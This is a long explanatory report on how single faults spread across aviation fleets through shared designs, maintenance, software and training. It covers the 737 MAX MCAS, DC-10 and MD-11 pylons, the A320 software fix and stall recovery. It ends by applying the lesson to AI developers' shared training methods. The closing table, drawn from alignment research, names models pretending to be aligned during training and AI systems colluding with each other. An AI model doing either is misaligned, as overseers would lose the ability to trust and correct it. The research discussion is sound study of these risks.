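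A second shortcut hid the danger of a single bad sensor. In its analysis of combined failures, Boeing had considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Because that case was already rated catastrophic before MCAS existed, and Boeing considered it extremely improbable, the company did not revise the analysis for MCAS. It never did the same analysis for the failure of just one sensor, which was much more likely.

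### Four seconds to react

Boeing counted on the pilots to stop a false activation by noticing the stabilizer moving, correcting it with the trim switches and, if necessary, cutting the power to its motor. FAA guidance suggested one second to recognize a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. In ten seconds, MCAS could move it the full 2.5 degrees.

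In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or any airline, and Boeing said that no rule required it to.

The four-second assumption was a poor industry standard. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The three-second part goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it, while a NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer response times even for faults the pilots expected. Any manufacturer that relied on the guidance could have made the same mistake.

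The pilots were not an independent safeguard either. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. These alarms distracted the pilots from the emergency the sensor had caused. Boeing had not tested the alarms' combined effect on crews in a simulator.

### Keeping pilot training the same

Airlines wanted pilots to move from the previous generation of 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing made this a design goal. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

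This goal affected both the design and what Boeing told others about it. In 2013, managers rejected an additional airspeed indicator partly because it might lead to simulator training. In June that year, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They wrote in their minutes that if they called it new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

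In March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who did so did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

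The FAA provisionally approved computer-based training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. Boeing had expected up to 16 hours. The next year, when some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions, Boeing's chief technical pilot argued against the sessions and talked at least one airline out of the idea.

Making two versions of an aircraft alike can improve safety, because pilots who switch between them are less likely to confuse their controls. But this holds only if pilots are told about the remaining differences, and Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX seem more like its predecessor than it was.

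Most of the fleet had another fault that the airlines did not know about. An alert was supposed to warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display. More than 80% of the fleet therefore had no working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as though it worked. A working alert might have helped crews and mechanics identify the bad sensor, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

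### Boeing employees checked Boeing's design

About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that handled delegated certification. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned about two technical staff to each Boeing programme.

The FAA chose which work to delegate to Boeing's unit. It initially let the unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA engineers had little chance of knowing how important those documents were. Boeing's descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and the company never updated some of them after making MCAS stronger. Summaries of the hazards reached the FAA too late for it to influence the design.

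Boeing's procedures also made it harder for its checkers to raise concerns. They had to try to settle questions inside the company before turning to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee documented four instances in which checkers on the MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests, although not all four involved breaking a rule. In 2015, one checker asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

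Closer FAA involvement would probably have helped. The reviewers believed that if the agency's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would likely have demanded a special analysis, because the software used the stabilizer in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. By the end of a false activation, pulling back on the control column might not be enough to counter it.

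The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

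### The first crash and the decision to keep flying

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators later rejected the photographs he offered as evidence of the repair because they showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabilizer's movement or how the crew had stopped it. The following morning another crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed.

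Within ten days, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. Both reminded pilots what to do if the stabilizer moved on its own, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. Later that month, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks.

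On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life, even with the emergency directive in force. According to the House committee, the main assumptions were 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of 30 years, and one pilot in 100 failing to respond correctly to a false activation.

The estimate is less alarming when expressed as a rate. If every aircraft made six flights a day for 30 years, the fleet would make about 315 million flights, and MCAS would add roughly 0.05 fatal crashes per million. The previous generation of 737s had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million flights from all causes. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, when only a few hundred aircraft would be flying. On the same assumptions, the chance of another MCAS crash before then was about 3%. This may help explain why the FAA thought it reasonable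 to rely on the directive.

But the result depends heavily on how often pilots are assumed to fail. If one in ten failed instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes across the fleet would be 150, and the chance of a crash before July would be about one in four. By December 2018, MCAS was known to have activated falsely on two Lion Air flights. One crew had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Two flights can't establish a failure rate, and these two were examined only because one crashed. Still, if each crew had only a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of them would fail was about 2%. The FAA also didn't know that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

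Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision by saying that cockpit design relies on pilots to intervene. Another argument was that investigators had not yet established the root cause. This was true of the formal investigation, but FAA administrator Stephen Dickson later confirmed in writing that the agency knew after the crash that a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

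### The second crash, the grounding and the redesign

The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems. Shortly after take-off its left sensor began giving false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the FAA's directive advised, but the aircraft was already flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and they could not turn the stabilizer by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

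The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the manual wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabilizer moves further out of position. The standard remedy may therefore no longer work if the crew reacts late. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces, so pilots who practised in it could not have felt the problem.

China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the United States did on 13 March, three days after the crash. According to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021), the grounding lasted 20 months. Airlines everywhere lost the use of the aircraft at almost the same time, however good their own pilots and mechanics were, but regulators were also able to stop the whole fleet within days.

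The FAA (2021) review of the redesign lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it with the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator before flying the MAX.

The Republican-controlled Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests for the 737 MAX's return to service. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and were meant to check one of the assumptions that had proved wrong.

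### Design, oversight, maintenance or crew

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, that sensor's bad calibration, missing information in the manuals, the incomplete maintenance log and poor coordination between the pilots. Ethiopia's investigators put much more weight on MCAS and on Boeing's failure to prepare pilots for it. The American and French investigation agencies agreed that MCAS was central to the Ethiopian crash but complained that the final report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed. The Ethiopians blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault, while the Americans thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

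The House committee mostly blamed Boeing for its design and secrecy, and the FAA for weak oversight. It reported allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines, but rejected the idea that the pilots were unusually incompetent. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The FAA had taken almost the opposite view a month before the second crash, when its officials briefed the committee's leaders. They focused on the Lion Air pilots and called the accident a "one-off".

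If we judge each cause by which crashes fixing it would have prevented, design deserves the most weight, followed by the oversight that should have caught the flaw. A version of MCAS that compared both sensors would almost certainly have prevented both crashes. Better maintenance would probably have saved the Lion Air flight but done little for the Ethiopian one, and better flying might have saved either aircraft. Boeing sells aircraft to airlines all over the world, and it can't assume that every mechanic and crew will perform at their best. Boeing itself instructed its engineers to try to remove a hazard or protect against it by design before relying on pilots.

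### How large an exception was it?

The two MAX crashes killed 346 people on board. In its year-end tallies, the Aviation Safety Network counted 556 deaths on airliners in 2018 and 283 in 2019, so the two crashes accounted for about 41% of the deaths in those years. From 2016 to 2025, Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents on large Western-built jets, with 1,115 deaths on board. The MAX crashes were 6% of those accidents and 31% of the deaths.

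Boeing also gives hull losses by type through 2025.

| Aircraft | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 |

The MAX's accident rate is nearly seven times the A320neo's, but there were only three accidents between the two types. The figures imply about 7 million flights by the MAX and 25 million by the A320neo. If the two types were equally safe, there would still be about a one in eight chance of the MAX having at least two of the three accidents. The main evidence against the original MAX is what investigators learned about MCAS.

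The rate also combines two different periods. Both hull losses happened before the grounding, and the MAX had none from its return to service through 2025. Even if all 387 aircraft had made six flights a day from May 2017 until the grounding, they would have made only about 1.5 million flights, for a rate of 1.3 fatal hull losses per million. The real rate must have been considerably higher, because Boeing delivered many of those aircraft late in the period. As the redesigned MAX keeps flying without a fatal crash, the lifetime rate will fall further below the original design's rate.

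### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend ending the practice, and it stated that the amount of delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if there is enough supervision. American regulators relied on delegation for decades while accident rates fell, and by 2019 US airlines had gone more than ten years with only one passenger death in an accident. This is fairly weak evidence for delegation, but it shows that the practice is compatible with very safe flying.

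The stronger argument for delegation is practical. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that aviation is too large, and safety depends on too much detail, for the FAA to directly oversee every design, factory and operation. Manufacturers also have engineers who know their aircraft better than any outsider. If the FAA took all the work back, it would need to hire many of the same specialists, and a small staff checking every routine item might have less time for dangerous problems.

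A regulator has to understand a system well enough to know whether it can safely delegate the system's review. The FAA got much of its information about MCAS from Boeing, which wanted approval and had reasons to make the software sound unimportant. A larger FAA staff would have helped only if Boeing had also given them a complete and current description of the software.

### Reforms after the crashes

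In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. Before the agency delegates certain findings about critical systems, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

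The inspector general made 14 recommendations in February 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general wanted the agency to go beyond the changes it had already made. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on modified designs, because that rule let the old sensors go without a new review.

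The 2020 law also created an expert panel to examine safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers with delegated authority. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations and reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit to reduce interference, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate against staff who raised concerns.

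Seven weeks before that report, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair part of the fuselage that had arrived damaged, then closed the plug without the four bolts that should have held it in place. The National Academies describe this as a loss of critical knowledge between supplier and manufacturer.

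The door plug accident resulted from a production fault and had nothing to do with MCAS. The approved design included the missing bolts, so a better design review would not have prevented the accident. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with similar plugs for inspection because they could have gone through the same faulty process. It also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

Boeing has since regained some authority. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated certification programme for three years. Each new MAX needs a certificate before delivery confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had issued these certificates itself since 2019, but in September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of them for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA test delegation by comparing how many defects each group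 finds in aircraft from the same factory. In October 2025 the FAA also raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month.

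## Other faults that spread through shared parts, software, maintenance and training

Other aircraft besides the 737 MAX have carried a single fault to many airlines. Older 737s had a rudder valve that could reverse the pilots' commands, and in November 2025 more than half of the world's A320-family jets needed a change to a flight computer. Shared maintenance and training methods have also spread mistakes, even though each airline could in principle have chosen its own.

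### A rudder valve that left no marks

In March 1991 United Airlines Flight 585, a 737-200, went out of control on its final approach to Colorado Springs, and all 25 people aboard died. The NTSB could not at first determine the cause. On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a 737-300, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 aboard. In June 1996 Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, another 737-200, suddenly yawed and rolled on its approach to Richmond, Virginia, but the crew kept control and landed safely.

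All three aircraft used the same kind of hydraulic unit to move the rudder. The unit's valve has two slides, one inside the other, so that one can still work if the other jams. According to the NTSB findings reproduced by FAA (2022), the secondary slide most likely jammed away from its neutral position in each case. The primary slide then travelled too far, and the rudder swung as far as the airflow allowed, opposite to the direction the pilots wanted.

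The NTSB took four and a half years to reach this conclusion about USAir 427. A jam of this kind can leave no obvious physical evidence. The aircraft was also badly fragmented, and its flight recorder stored only 11 kinds of data, compared with about 450 on a cargo jet that crashed in 2025. Investigators relied on computer simulations, flight tests in the wake of another aircraft, and valves and other hardware from dozens of aircraft.

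Air & Space Magazine's *Probable Cause* recounts that Boeing blamed the pilots and the pilots' union blamed the aircraft. In submissions collected in AVweb's *USAir 427*, Boeing argued that a theory can become the official probable cause only with conclusive evidence. The union pointed out that some jams leave no marks. Boeing's standard would protect a manufacturer from guesswork, but it would make a fault like this almost impossible to establish from one crash.

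The NTSB's case was stronger because it could compare three events, each at a different airline. The Eastwind flight was especially useful because its crew could describe what had happened and the valve was intact. The NTSB later revised its report on United 585 to give the same probable cause as for USAir 427.

FlightGlobal reported that US airlines had fitted redesigned valves to their 737s by 2001. According to Lopez, the NTSB also wanted every 737 to have a "reliably redundant" rudder system. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a new rudder control system within six years, so the last deadline came about 17 years after the first crash. Boeing had built about 2,000 737s by the time of that crash and built many more during the investigation.

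### An engine-removal shortcut at three airlines

On 25 May 1979, American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, was taking off from Chicago when its left engine and pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, tore away and cut hydraulic lines. The left wing's slats, panels that extend from its front edge to provide lift at low speed, retracted. The wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people aboard and two on the ground.

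Mechanics had damaged the pylon during maintenance. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had recommended work on bearings in the pylon and instructed mechanics in its manual to remove the engine before the pylon. American's mechanics instead removed both as one unit with a forklift, which AVM Magazine says saved 200 hours. The pylon weighed 1,865 pounds alone and 13,477 pounds with the engine attached, according to the accident report, NTSB (1979). The forklift could not position this load precisely. During reinstallation, the unit could pivot, strike the fitting on the wing and crack the pylon's rear mount.

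American Airlines had developed the method without the manufacturer's agreement, according to FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*. The airline tested the method and thought it safe, but didn't adequately consider how the forklift might cause damage. FAA rules allowed the airline to develop and approve its own maintenance procedures.

Continental also used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit, while United used an overhead hoist. AVM Magazine says both airlines copied American, but the FAA says Continental developed its method independently. If the FAA is right, American and Continental, which had the same heavy engines and the same wish to save time, made the same mistake without sharing a procedure. In the software experiments, programs written separately likewise failed on the same hard inputs.

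Continental's mechanics cracked the mount on one DC-10 in December 1978 and on another in February 1979, and both times maintenance staff heard the metal break. The airline attributed both incidents to maintenance error, repaired the aircraft and told neither McDonnell Douglas nor the FAA. American's mechanics did the work that led to the crash after both incidents, about eight weeks before the accident, so a prompt warning to other DC-10 operators could have prevented it.

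Investigators counted nine DC-10s with fractures of this kind, including the one that crashed. Airlines had used the one-unit method for 88 of 175 pylon removals, according to AVM Magazine, so the method probably cracked the mount about one time in ten. An airline could therefore use the shortcut many times and think it was working well.

The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate on 6 June, 12 days after the crash, and restored it on 13 July. The suspension also grounded the DC-10s of airlines that had always followed the manual. The FAA did not yet know whether the maintenance method, the design or both were at fault. It later ordered changes to the stall warnings as well.

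### Another lost engine, in 2025

On 4 November 2025 UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. It climbed only about 30 feet before crashing into industrial buildings, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. McDonnell Douglas had developed the MD-11 from the DC-10, and in both accidents the pylon came away at its rear mount.

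The physical causes were different. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in the two lugs, the metal loops that hold a bearing in the rear mount. Investigators looked for earlier damage to the mount's upper flange, the part that the forklift had cracked in 1979, and found none. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the bearing's outer ring had cracked all the way around, starting from a groove that was part of its design. Banning the forklift method could not have prevented this failure.

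Boeing, which bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had assumed that if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine. But both lugs held the same bearing, and a broken ring could damage both, so the second lug was not an independent safeguard.

Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) traces the warnings back to 2002, when an operator told Boeing about a broken ring and a bent lug. Investigators found that ten such bearing failures had occurred before the crash. Airlines had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, with only two reported to both and one to neither. In 2007 mechanics found a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's review board decided that the bearing failure was not a safety issue.

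Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new part in a 2008 service letter, a type of notice usually used for routine information. Boeing didn't mention the cracked lug in the letter. In an updated letter in 2011, Boeing told airlines about four failures but said they would not endanger a flight, and it still allowed airlines to fit the old bearing. UPS read both letters and decided it didn't need to act.

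In 2014 Boeing asked to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights. Under the old limit, mechanics would have had to inspect the lugs about 1,100 flights before the crash, and might have found the cracks, depending on how fast they were growing.

The companies disagree about who should have acted. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that UPS never required the enhanced inspections that Boeing had recommended. UPS blames Boeing's mistaken assurance that a bearing failure would not endanger a flight. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at hearings in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the risk. UPS's defence is reasonable about the lug damage, because Boeing knew about it and left it out of the letters. The NTSB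 will give the official probable cause in its final report. In July 2026, it expected to publish the report in late 2026 or early 2027.

The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days after the crash. On 14 November it extended the order to the DC-10 and the related MD-10, because their pylons had a similar design. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) puts the number of affected US-registered aircraft at 167. UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three.

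The grounding lasted about six months. In May 2026 the FAA let MD-11s fly again if they had new bearings and more frequent inspections. FedEx began returning its 29 aircraft to service (Kulisch, *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*), but UPS had retired its MD-11s.

The 1979 and 2025 accidents had different mechanical causes, but in both cases airlines flying the same design had not shared everything they had learned about it. Continental did not tell others about its cracked mounts, and the reports of broken MD-11 bearings were divided between Boeing and the FAA.

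### A software update on about 6,000 jets

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320-family jet, briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height, but some passengers were injured. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) traces the vulnerability to a software update for one of the aircraft's computers.

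EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November, though they could first fly an aircraft without passengers to a maintenance site. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, warns that in the worst case the fault could push an aircraft beyond its structural limits. It describes the computer only as a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue event, which means EASA acted before the computer's role was proven.

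About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, according to ch-aviation (2025) and Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Reuters attributes the figure to industry sources and says it is more than half of the global A320-family fleet. Airbus gave no number in its announcement.

Airlines fixed the problem quickly because most only had to restore an earlier version of the software. This took a few hours at most, and mechanics could do it between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Jets without the affected version kept flying, so airlines lost much less capacity than they would have in a full grounding.

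The trigger is still worrying because a strong burst of solar radiation could reach many aircraft within the same few hours, whereas two pylon bearings are unlikely to break on the same day. Regulators had good reason to act after a single event, even though a burst would not necessarily corrupt the same data on every aircraft.

### One flight plan that stopped two systems

Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, had a main computer system and a backup for processing flight plans. On 28 August 2023 the main system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included two waypoints with the same name, both outside the UK. The software could not identify which part of the route crossed British airspace, so it stopped and handed over to the backup. Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage* explains that the backup followed the same steps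 with the same data and stopped too.

Both systems were down within 20 seconds, according to The Stack. Staff then had to process plans by hand, and capacity fell from 800 an hour to about 60. More than 700,000 passengers had delays or cancellations. Aviation News Online reports that about 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled and another 95,000 waited more than three hours.

The backup was a second copy of the same program, and a second copy gives no protection against an input that the first cannot handle. The main system had run since 2018 without this happening, so its years of normal service gave little evidence of whether the backup would help when it did.

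Nobody was hurt. NATS explains that the system entered a fail-safe mode because it could not safely reject a plan it could not interpret. Stopping kept possibly wrong data from reaching controllers, who could limit traffic to what staff could handle. NATS had a solution in place when it delivered its first report, within about ten days. A fault that stops every copy of a system can be expensive without hurting anyone if people can fall back on a slower method.

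### When the training itself is wrong

The crew of American 191 had to follow a procedure that did not fit their emergency. American's procedure after an engine failure was to climb at a speed called V2, which was 153 knots on that flight. V2 allows for the loss of an engine's thrust but assumes that the wing is undamaged. The DC-10 had reached 172 knots, so the crew slowed down towards V2. The left wing stalled at 159 knots because its slats had retracted.

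Thirteen pilots later flew the accident in a simulator. Those who copied the crew's control movements, or followed the cockpit display that guided pilots towards V2, lost control. Many who lowered the nose and gained speed as soon as the roll began recovered. But these pilots knew what was coming, whereas the real crew had lost their stall warning and could not see the wing from the cockpit. American Airlines afterwards told crews to keep any extra speed they already had.

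Stall recovery is a broader example, because airlines around the world taught much the same method for decades. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air becomes too large, and the reliable remedy is to lower the nose. But pilots mainly practised the approach to a stall at low altitude, where they learned to add full power at the first warning and lose as little height as possible. The FAA's test standards specified "minimal loss of altitude", and many examiners marked pilots down for losing more than about 100 feet.

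This can work if the aircraft is only close to a stall and the engines have plenty of spare power. But once the wing has stalled, trying to hold altitude can keep it stalled. Adding power also tends to raise the nose of a jet with engines under its wings, and at cruising altitude the engines have little extra thrust.

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop, slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, the captain added power and pulled the column back. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. On 1 June that year, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the pilot raised the nose. When the stall warning sounded, he applied full power and mostly kept pulling back until the aircraft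 hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

Neither crash proves the training was to blame. The NTSB thought the Colgan captain's reaction looked more like surprise and confusion than a learned technique, though it found that airline training did not prepare crews for a full stall. French investigators concluded that the Air France pilots never understood that they had stalled, and a better recovery method helps only if pilots know when to use it. Still, the old training rewarded pilots for holding altitude and gave them almost no practice in giving it up.

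Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers agreed on a new procedure that begins with lowering the nose, even if the aircraft loses height. The FAA adopted it in guidance issued in August 2012, three and a half years after the Colgan crash. A 2013 rule required US airlines to train pilots in full stalls, but gave them until March 2019, partly because many simulators could not reproduce one realistically.

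This mistake came from training rather than aircraft design. Airlines, examiners and regulators taught it to pilots of many aircraft types, so buying both Boeings and Airbuses gave an airline no protection. The same organizations then taught pilots the correction.

### Slow to recognize, often quick to correct

The table compares how long authorities took to recognize each problem with how long the problem took to correct. Recognition time runs from the first event now known to an official finding or a fleet-wide order.

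| Case | What shared the fault | Time to recognize it | Correction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 rudder valve | About 2,000 aircraft built by 1991 | 8 years | New valves in US fleet by 2001, new control system due by 2008 | 157 |
| DC-10 engine removal | Shortcut at three US airlines | Under 6 months | Fleet grounded for 37 days | 273 |
| MD-11 pylon bearing | 167 US aircraft, including related types | 23 years | Fleet grounded for about 6 months | 15 |
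| A320 flight computer | About 6,000 aircraft | 29 days | A few hours for most aircraft | 0 |
| UK flight-plan system | Main system and backup | Same day | Within about 10 days | 0 |
| Stall recovery | Pilots at airlines worldwide | Decades | New US guidance in 3½ years, full-stall training in 10 | 278, with other causes involved |

The MD-11 bearing and the 737 valve remained dangerous mainly because nobody with authority understood them. Once the FAA recognized a danger in the MD-11, it grounded the fleet in four days. After that, the time needed to fix a fault depended mostly on what had to change. An airline can reload old software overnight, but new rudder controls need design work, parts and hangar space, and a new training rule may need better simulators.

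Less serious events preceded several of the disasters. Sharing a design gave investigators more chances to see a fault, but only if operators reported what they saw and someone compared the reports. Even then, a report classified as minor can be overlooked among the others. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its safety agreement, according to Aviation Week.

### Why a uniform fleet can learn faster

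Suppose an industry makes 10 million flights a year, and each aircraft design has one hidden fault that causes a crash once in 10 million flights. Suppose also that one crash is enough for investigators to find the fault and fix it everywhere. If all airlines fly the same design, they can expect a crash after about a year, and that will be the only one.

If they instead fly ten designs in equal numbers, there are ten faults to find. Each design makes only a million flights a year, so its fault takes an average of ten years to cause a crash. The expected number of crashes in the first ten years is

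10 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 6.3

and there will be ten before all the faults are gone. The diverse industry starts with the same crash rate as the uniform one but takes much longer to improve.

Slow correction does not reverse this result. If airlines keep flying each type for L years after its first crash, the average number of crashes in the long run is 1 + L for the uniform fleet and 10 + L for the diverse one. An eight-year delay adds eight crashes to each average, making them 9 and 18.

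This result depends on faults causing accidents one at a time. If the first trigger affected every aircraft at once, a uniform industry would have no chance to learn from the first crash, while a diverse one might lose only a tenth of its aircraft. The British flight-plan failure was a small example of this, because the backup system received the same input as the main system seconds later and also failed.

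The MD-11 and A320 cases fit the idea that the industry learns faster from larger fleets. Bearing failures on the MD-11, a rare aircraft, occurred about once every two years. The A320 family is among the most common, and an event on one flight led to a worldwide order within a month. But the A320 event was also sudden and well recorded, and the problem was cheap to fix. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of fleet size.

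### What the cases leave out

These cases are well documented because they involved serious failures or great disruption. Most shared faults attract far less attention. Boeing's 4,000 yearly reports lead to 50 to 100 airworthiness directives, each for a fault likely to exist in other copies of the same design. Regulators deal with one or two common faults a week in Boeing aircraft alone, usually before anyone dies. Anyone who studied only the famous accidents would overestimate how often a shared fault becomes a disaster.

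Case reports also can't show how many faults standardization prevented. Investigators can count the deaths caused by a rudder valve, but they can't count the people who lived because a crew using another airline's checklist noticed a wrong switch setting, or because a directive required a part to be replaced in time. They also can't count the faults that more varied fleets would have had. If half of the 737s had used a valve from another maker, the valve that jammed would probably have caused fewer crashes, but the other valve might have had its own fault, and there would have been fewer flights on which to discover it.

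## What AI developers share: safety methods, outside checks and failures

Competing frontier developers train their models in much the same way. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Most widely used safety methods belong to the last two stages, so companies that share no code may still depend on the same assumptions.

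### Seven alignment methods and what could defeat them

An alignment method is a way of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) asks which of seven conditions could make each of seven such methods fail.

Three of the methods add little to the cost of ordinary training. With human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. With AI feedback, another model does some or all of the comparing, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

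The other four are less established. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the developer trains a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.

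| Condition | Methods it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the method's cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
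| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

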